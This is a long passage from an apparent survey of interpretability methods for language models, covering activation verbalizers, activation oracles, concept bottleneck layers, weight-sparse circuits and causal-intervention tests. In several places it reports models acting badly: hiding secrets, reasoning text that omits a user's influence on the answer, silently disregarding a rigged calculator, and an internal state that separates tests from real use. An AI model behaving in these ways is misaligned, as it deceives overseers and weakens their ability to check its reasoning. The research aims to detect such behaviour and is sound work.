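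The normally trained NLA's claims were not much more plausible, at 7.6%, down from 21% before the main training. These figures come from a small model and limited data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far fewer false claims, yet it explains less of the variance, about 0.61. A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that the text is true. One likely reason is that the descriptions usually quote the final token correctly, even when everything else is wrong, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that quote.

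The reconstructor is also unreliable for checking individual claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor of one public NLA to test which of two descriptions fit an activation better. On this test, the NLA's own description fit better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it fit better than a fluent alternative with one false claim added only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the difference from chance is uncertain.

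### Asking questions about an activation

Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations. Researchers introduced this approach in 2024 and called the task LatentQA. They gave a model instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during the conversation. They then trained a second model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", using the instructions as the source of correct answers.

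In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended the training to about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation. They tested the resulting models, called activation oracles, on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the model follows a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

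An investigator can ask an oracle about the property that matters, whereas an NLA's explanation may never mention it. But the question also hints at the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether the model thinks a user is Russian could guess, and they doubt that anyone would have thought to ask that question.

Oracles may not need the activation to answer correctly. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on LatentQA and tested it on facts such as a country's currency. It averaged 64%, and so did the same model without this training when it saw only the original text and the question.

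Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about imaginary people with made-up foods, sports and countries. A reader that had not learned these facts got none of the questions right, even though the activations came from a model that had learned them. When only the reader had learned the facts, it answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject. A reader that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero, because the model under study had never learned the answers.

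Karvonen and colleagues got better results on a similar test that assigned ordinary foods and sports to imaginary people. The prompts contained only a person's name, and the oracles had not learned the facts. The oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly for open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, compared with about 5% for open models without oracle training. So more varied training seems to help oracles get at least some information from activations.

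*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports mostly negative results from further tests on Qwen 3 models. Almost half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. One experiment used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's attempts at math problems. Each phrase could follow either a complete problem or one missing essential information, so the model's internal state should have differed even though the words were the same. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. It did better when the researchers steered the model slightly toward talking like a pirate, and detected the change before it was visible in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data only modestly reduced vagueness and invented answers.

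### Asking the model itself

It would be much cheaper to ask the model why it answered as it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 when it adds 36 and 59 shows that such an explanation can be wrong about the method. It could still be useful for predicting what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. Another model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

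$$\frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% gains 9 of the 30 remaining points, so it scores 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

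5% to 15% of explanations misled all five models making predictions. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

Even a good score on this test is weak evidence of how the model reached its answers. If a model explains that it answered "Austin" because Dallas is in Texas, we can correctly predict that it will answer "Sacramento" for Oakland, even if it has memorized both answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation may also change the answer. The explanation can also differ from one run to the next.

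Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model reads this text while producing later tokens, so the text can directly affect the answer, but the answer may not depend on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments in which the answer often stayed the same after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. In other experiments, models followed a misleading hint in the prompt without mentioning it. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Qwen 3 32B reliably changed its answer to some moral questions when the prompt included the user's opinion, and it defended the new answer in its written reasoning without referring to that opinion. The researchers selected questions on which the answer changed, so the example doesn't show how common this is.

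### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that an NLA description only has to identify an activation, not explain what the activation does. They imagine a reconstructor that recovers only the concept of Texas. The descriptions "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would get the same score, although only the first hints at how the model arrived at Texas. A description with an invented reason could also score well if it identified the same activation.

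Suppose an NLA wrote that the model was thinking of Texas because Dallas is there, and was about to name the state's capital. That description would be equally plausible whether the model takes the two-step route or represents Texas as a by-product and gets "Austin" through the shortcut. An NLA describes one activation at a time, while the connection from Texas to "Austin" runs through several layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses.

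Another method can sometimes fill this gap. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the calculator. An attribution graph supported most of this account. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model used the calculator, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for the calculator's result did. But the graph also showed that the model had attended to the calculator's result, so "ignored" was too strong.

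It is harder to check whether a model secretly believes that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions suggested Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate generally fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model toward the idea of being tested. These results suggest that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this state could represent another feature of tests, such as artificial wording, and the NLA might still describe it as a belief about being tested.

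They propose checking the explanatory part of a description by editing it, as in the rabbit experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstructed activation, the reconstruction score provides no support for that part. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and see whether its behavior changes as the explanation predicts. Such a test can show that a state affects the answer, but the description of the state may still be wrong. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, steering could have had the same effect whether the edited state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer.

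## Models built so that their concepts can be read

Researchers apply the dictionaries, lenses and verbalizers described so far to a finished model to work out what its numbers represent. Some researchers instead change the training so that people can read parts of the model from the start. One design computes the output from a layer of named concepts. Another removes most of the model's connections so that people can trace the rest.

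### A layer of named concepts

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It converts the input $x$ into one number per concept, then computes a score for each possible answer from those numbers alone. The second step is usually linear:

$$c = \phi(x), \qquad \text{score}_i = b_i + \sum_j W_{ij} \, c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is how strongly concept $j$ is present, $W_{ij}$ is the weight from that concept to answer $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. Concept $j$ contributes exactly $W_{ij} c_j$ to answer $i$, so nobody has to estimate its contribution.

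In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied this design to language models. They asked ChatGPT for concepts relevant to each category in a classification task. A separate model then scored how close each concept was in meaning to each training text, and these scores became the targets for the concept layer. They placed this layer on top of RoBERTa, a small language model, and added a linear layer with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

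| Task | Number of concepts | Accuracy with concept layer | Accuracy of ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (positive or negative) | 208 | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews (positive or negative) | 248 | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News articles (4 topics) | 216 | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopedia entries (14 topics) | 476 | 99.3% | 99.2% |

One Yelp review praised the lobster tails but complained about the price, and the model classified it as negative. When the researchers switched off the concept "overpriced", the model classified the review as positive. This would happen if, for example, "overpriced" added 4 to the negative score while "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" together added 3 to the positive score. Switching off "overpriced" changed 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive.

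### When a concept carries more than its name

A concept's value can carry information that its name does not mention, a problem known as leakage. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would still be exactly right, but anyone who relied on the name would misunderstand the model's answer.

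One step in Sun and colleagues' method seems likely to encourage leakage. To correct mistakes in the concept scores, they set a concept's target to zero whenever the text belongs to a different category from the concept. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, its target is zero for every positive review, including one that complains about the price. The model could therefore learn to predict first whether a review is negative, then adjust the value of "overpriced" to match. This step raised accuracy by 3.5% on average, closing most of the gap between the uncorrected version and the ordinary model.

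A separate language model found a clear complaint about prices in 79% of the reviews that changed when the researchers switched off "overpriced". The other 21% may be that model's mistakes, or "overpriced" may have signalled more general dissatisfaction in those reviews.

Sun and colleagues also asked people how well each concept's name fit the texts that activated it most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. They describe this as a test of faithfulness, but it can't rule out leakage, because a text can fit the name well while the concept's value also reflects something the name doesn't describe.

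### When nobody can list the concepts

A few hundred concepts may be enough to sort reviews, but no list covers everything a general-purpose model might write about. Sun and colleagues therefore added an unlabeled layer beside the concept layer for text generation, and the model predicts the next token from both. However, the model can bypass the named concepts by encoding all the useful information in the unlabeled layer.

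To discourage this, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts from the unlabeled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier fail. They tested the method on Llama 3 8B, using each dataset's categories as the named concepts. When they strongly activated the concept for one type of news, the model wrote that type of news 85% of the time, compared with 52% without the extra training. For the 14 encyclopedia topics, the extra training raised the success rate from 21% to 76%.

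The concept layer had a mixed effect on text quality, measured by perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less accurately. Generated Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary model, but generated encyclopedia entries had a slightly lower perplexity than the ordinary model's. The researchers consider these differences minor because incoherent text can score around 500. A larger limitation is that four news categories explain very little about why a model produced a particular word.

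### Steerling's 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, tried to cover general text with a much longer list. It used a language model to attach about 500 million tags to 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". Another model labeled the roughly 11 billion passages in the training data. The company then trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that learns to fill in masked tokens and can generate several tokens at once.

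In a small study of the concept names, people who saw only the words most associated with a concept found a recognizable idea in 55% of cases. Other participants rated names without knowing where they came from and gave the automatically generated names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

Steerling's concept layer comes after all of its transformer layers and splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

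$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the other two parts miss. Because the last step is linear, the logit of any token $y$ splits in the same way, where $W_y$ is that token's row in the output table:

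$$\text{logit}_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

This split is exact by definition, much as error terms make an attribution graph match the model's output. Its value depends on how much of the logit comes from concepts that people can read. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and there are three times as many unnamed ones. To read those, someone would have to label them after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

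*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. It reported almost no loss in performance. But in the 2026 report, removing the remainder from a smaller model lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would give 25%. Guide Labs kept the remainder and trained the model to rely on it less.

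The company also tried to limit leakage by sometimes replacing the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training. In another small-scale test, phasing these labels out completely didn't change the model's performance. But the words each concept promoted matched its name less well, with an automated rating of about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the model continued to receive correct labels half the time. A model can therefore perform just as well with less accurate concept names, so developers can't detect the problem from performance alone.

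Ismail and colleagues found that, at equal compute, the concept layer imposed a modest penalty that did not grow with scale. Guide Labs reached a similar conclusion in 2026, but the models in its comparison used less than 1/200 of the compute used for Steerling-8B. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters.

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B. It is hard to tell from these comparisons how much the concept layer itself lowers scores, because the other models were trained with at least twice as much compute and on different data. Guide Labs found that it had masked too many tokens late in the main training run, which lowered some of Steerling's scores, though further training recovered much of the loss.

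### Setting most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from OpenAI that makes a model's connections easier to read. A weight connects one unit of a model to another, so a model with few nonzero weights has few connections to trace. After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually keep fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero.

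A sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once, but any feature may still connect to any other. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that the main advantage of sparse weights is that they rule out interference weights, the accidental connections that make large models hard to read. Sparse weights also give the residual stream natural axes, which it lacks in an ordinary model, because rotating the stream of a sparse model would generally turn many of its zero weights into nonzero ones. Individual entries in the stream are therefore more likely to mean something.

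The researchers trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform it well with every other unit fixed at its average activation.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. The first MLP reads the opening mark and writes two signals to the stream at that position. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it shows where the quotation starts. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
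2. A later attention head uses the first signal to decide where to look and copies the second. At the end of the quotation, it therefore attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The complete circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. It explains both which positions the head attends to and what information it takes from them, whereas an attribution graph with frozen attention explains only what information the head takes. The circuit also describes how the model handles this kind of text in general, not just one prompt.

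Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. A very long list dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it often did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

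This second circuit is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Each of the three circuits they studied in detail took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret.

### The price of sparse weights

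Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted text about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at the same performance on the tasks. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

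But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed both problems in November 2026. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce the compute needed, but they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

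*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, tested whether people could explain single weights instead of whole circuits. It found convincing explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. The same weight can still play different roles in different circuits.

The circuits themselves are more controversial. Gao and colleagues showed that their circuits could perform the tasks on their own, and that removing them from the full model severely hurt its performance. But *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match what the full model computes. A search for the smallest set of units that can do a task might find a method that the full model does not normally use.

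### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention and MLP step. The training encouraged runs that start in one model and continue in the other to make the same predictions as the ordinary model. Each bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are also parts of a working model with few connections.

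To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark from double to single, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. The effect was smaller when they made a similar change to a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon.

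These experiments show that the ordinary model responds to concepts found in the sparse one, but not that it closes quotations through the same connections. The researchers chose the signals by hand and call the results preliminary. They suggest that training a bridged model only on text related to a behavior such as deception could make the approach practical for larger models.

### Which design exposes the connections

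Steerling exposes the last connection, from a concept to the output. Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients to find which words in the prompt activated a concept, so this part of the explanation is again an attribution score, which leaves out the steps between the words and the concept. Steerling provides a better baseline for integrated gradients than most models do, because it learned during training to treat a masked token as missing information.

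Suppose Steerling answered "Austin" and its concept layer listed "Texas" and "state capitals". The layer only adds the concepts' contributions, like the machine that counted "capital" and "Dallas" separately. If the model combined the two concepts to find the answer, it did so in the 32 transformer layers before the concept layer. Those layers are no easier to read than an ordinary model's. The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises the concern that training a model to produce labeled concepts might make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Steerling's concepts do affect its logits, but the earlier layers could compute an answer first and then activate concepts that fit it.

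A steering experiment also suggests that earlier layers do not always represent concepts the way the concept layer does. Guide Labs added the directions of randomly chosen concepts to the activations in earlier layers, and about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strong the change. The company attributes this to the model's lack of training on such changes, and steering improved after it trained the model to respond to them.

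Weight-sparse models expose connections throughout the network, including those that determine which tokens the model attends to. But their units are not labeled, and Gao and colleagues found that some concepts are still spread over several units that also have other functions. They also trained their models only on Python code, so these models can't show how a general-purpose model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

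## Testing whether an exposed connection is real

Attribution graphs, J-lens swaps and sparse circuits all produce claims that one concept led to another. Such a claim should pass five tests. This is what they would involve for the claim that Texas led to "Austin" on the Dallas prompt:

| Test | Result we would expect if the claim is right |
|---|---|
| Remove the concept | Suppressing Texas lowers the logit of "Austin" |
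| Insert the concept | Putting Texas in place of California on the Oakland prompt changes "Sacramento" to "Austin" |
| Predict the size | The logit changes by about as much as the explanation predicts |
| Make an unrelated change | Suppressing equally strong features unrelated to Texas leaves "Austin" in place |
| Repeat the analysis | A new dictionary, trained from different starting values, shows the same link |

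The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested removal and insertion but were a weaker test of size. A claim can pass some of these tests and still be wrong.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends removal and insertion from a single link to a whole algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match each of its variables to a part of the network's activations so that changing the variable and changing the matching part always have the same effect on the output.

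A common example is a task with four items in two pairs, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes $L$, whether the left pair matches, and $R$, whether the right pair matches. It then answers yes if $L$ and $R$ agree.

| | Items | $L$ | $R$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source run | D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
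| Base run with $L$ from the source run | | No | No | Yes |

Suppose we think part of a network's activation represents $L$. We copy that part from the source run into the base run. If we are right, the network should now answer yes, even though it answered no on both original inputs. Copying the source run's answer would not produce a yes. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and call the share of correct predictions the interchange intervention accuracy.

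Individual neurons may not represent $L$, so a method called distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a map $\phi$ that converts the activation into new coordinates. If the table $D$ selects the coordinates for $L$, the edited activation is

$$\hat{h} = \phi^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

In the usual version, $\phi$ is linear and essentially rotates the activation, so $L$ corresponds to one or more directions.

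### A map that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that causal abstraction tells us nothing unless we limit how complex the map can be. Their argument has these steps:

1. We conclude that a network implements an algorithm when we find a map under which interventions on the two agree.
2. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear or simple.
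3. Without such a limit, a perfect map exists between almost any network and any algorithm for the same task.
4. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

The proof of the third step relies on several assumptions. The main ones are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Under these assumptions, a complex enough map can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the map performs the computation that we attribute to the network.

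This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, it perfectly matched Pythia language models with random weights, although these models cannot do the task.

One response is to allow only linear maps. As the largest model in the experiment learned the task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, and they would miss any concept that the model stores in a more complicated way.

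Researchers can also test the map on inputs that differ substantially from its training data. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used new names, a problem that new sentences with familiar names would not have exposed.

The objection is weaker against sparse autoencoders and the J-lens, which represent concepts as fixed directions. A similar worry applies more strongly to natural language autoencoders, because the verbalizer is a whole language model.

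### Eighty-five circuits for one function

Limiting the map does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "only the left" and "only the right".

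The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543. The researchers also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

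These explanations meet the usual standards but disagree about what the network computes or where, so meeting those standards cannot show which one is right. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation, and there is no obvious reason for a network to use the simplest method.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

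Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. That reply holds for some purposes, as it did for feature dictionaries, but not for the claim that the model used Texas to reach "Austin". For that claim, they suggest stricter tests, such as checking that the parts left out of a circuit don't matter. A circuit that works by itself shows only that its parts are sufficient, and the weight-sparse circuits in the last section may have the same problem.

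It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models, which learn many tasks at once. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, but they found no significant change beyond four tasks. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show that it does.

### Edits that work through unused pathways

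An intervention can also change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, and we want the network to behave as if the input were 5. We could run the network on 5 and copy either $h_3$ or the activation along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally.

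| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with $h_3$ copied | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the combined direction copied | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both edits give 5. But copying the combined direction leaves $h_3$ at 1 and works by activating $h_2$, which is never active on a real input.

An edit along a direction can succeed only if the activation along that direction differs between the two inputs and changing it can affect the output. In this example, $h_1$ differs between the inputs and $h_2$ can affect the output, so a successful edit along a direction that combines them does not show that the model uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in many MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, at least three quarters of the dimensions of an MLP's neuron activations have no effect on its output.

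They used DAS to look for one in GPT-2 small, with sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Copying an entire MLP activation from a sentence with the names in the other order slightly strengthened the correct answer. Copying only its component along a single direction cut the correct name's lead by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Copying along a direction in the residual stream reversed the lead on average, changed 74.8% of the answers, and kept most of its effect in a similar check.

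In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this check can reject a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, removing the part of the $h_3$ direction that does not affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and copying along this remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so the genuine one looks worse. If we rescale the remainders to length 1, both give 5. The check cannot separate the two directions in this network, because the network has only one output and the two remainders differ only in length.

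Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in their example, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions, though in a transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components. Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because copying the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components normally contribute to an answer, so one that halves the lead is still important.

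Edits often produce activations that the model would not produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found this with three common methods, including DAS and SAE reconstructions. It also notes that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by as much as 15. Unnatural activations are harmless if what is unusual about them doesn't affect later layers, but they can mislead researchers if they trigger hidden pathways.

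To test how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every unedited test prompt. They trained DAS on the altered models to change "he" to "she" or the reverse, then switched the pathways off to see whether each successful edit depended on them. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits got most of their effect from the planted pathways. On GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced this share to below 5%.

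Two common measures of how far an edited activation is from normal ones did worse than chance at identifying these edits. Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers. Their test limits each neuron in those layers to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's lead disappears.

When this test was applied to the original models, with nothing planted, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was versions of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. In one model, about 30% of their successes on a verb-agreement task showed signs of an unused pathway.

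These results are reassuring about ordinary edits, but the test missed nearly all edits that worked through planted pathways when only the combination of neurons was unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of these edits, compared with 80% to 94% when individual neurons left their normal range.

### Features close to the cutoff

A method can predict how an edit changes a model's features without predicting how the edit changes the model's output. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied pairs of SAEs at neighboring layers of small Pythia models. In the main pair, each SAE has 32,768 features and keeps the 16 with the highest scores at each token. Li removed one feature at the earlier layer and recorded the effect at the later one.

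An ordinary attribution graph uses slopes to predict how the later scores change, but assumes that the same features stay active. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and removing an earlier feature changes two of the scores by 0.1:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | True activation after | Ordinary graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
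| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |

Feature 3 replaces feature 2, so two small changes in scores cause two large changes in activations. In the five public pairs of this type, removing one feature changed the set of active later features in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that entered or left that set accounted for most of the total change. This was much less of a problem in a pair of SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, because their features enter and leave at an activation of zero.

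Li's correction, the margin graph, predicts the change in every score and then selects the top features again. If $p$ holds the scores before the edit, $z$ the activations, $\widehat{\Delta p}$ the predicted changes, and $P$ keeps only the features that were already active, the predictions are

$$\hat{z}_{\text{ordinary}} = z + P\,\widehat{\Delta p}, \qquad \hat{z}_{\text{margin}} = \text{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big)$$

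Li divided the size of each prediction's error by the size of the true change in activations, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and predicting no change scores 1. On the main pair, the median error was 0.121 for the margin graph and 0.739 for the ordinary graph. The margin graph's advantage shrank when Li removed several features at once, and with 16 removed, the ordinary graph had the lower error.

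Li then inserted the predicted features into the model and let it continue. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The error was the difference, in logits, between the predicted and actual change in the correct verb's lead.

| Features inserted at the later layer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact features after the edit | 0.269 |
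| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

Even the exact features did worse than no change, so poor feature predictions cannot be the main problem. The explanation is that an SAE reconstructs only part of an activation. If $G$ holds the feature directions and $r$ is the remainder that the SAE misses, the activation is

$$x = Gz + r$$

When feature 3 replaces feature 2 in the example, the reconstruction changes by $3.1(g_3 - g_2)$, which is large unless the two features have similar directions. If the activation itself has changed only slightly, the remainder must have changed by almost the opposite amount, so the two changes nearly cancel in the model.

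Li's test inserts the new features but keeps the old remainder, so nothing cancels the jump. The margin graph correctly predicts the jump and therefore produces a worse activation. The ordinary graph misses the jump, so its features are less accurate but its activation is closer to the real one. Consistent with this, the change in the reconstruction from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times the entire change in the model's activation.

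If feature B switches off when we remove concept A in the removal test, B may have been close to the cutoff, and the model's activation may have barely changed. We therefore need to check the output, or at least the activation itself, as well as the list of active features. The transcoders used for circuit tracing also switch features on and off at a threshold, but Li did not test them.

The result for the output comes from one task and one pair of SAEs in a 70-million-parameter model. Li had planned another task but excluded it because the model did not perform it well enough. Running the model again also gives the exact features, and on a graphics processor this took less than a third as long as the margin graph.

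### Repeated runs and random networks

Li also tested whether SAEs trained from different random starting values find the same connections. The comparison scores 1 if one run's graph exactly reproduces another's and 0 if it is no better than an empty graph. Matching each feature to at most one feature in the other run gave only 0.22. Allowing a feature to correspond to a combination of several features raised the score to 0.57.

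The score was higher, 0.85, for connections between features that were active in the original run. But it fell to 0.47 when Li counted only the features that were active in the other run. Most of the drop came from features just below the cutoff, since adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of it.

Two runs can therefore contain much of the same information about connections and still produce graphs that look different. Requiring the same link between the same two features seems too strict. A more reasonable test is whether groups of features with the same meaning are connected in both runs. The route through Texas does well on this looser test, since researchers have found it in models from three companies.

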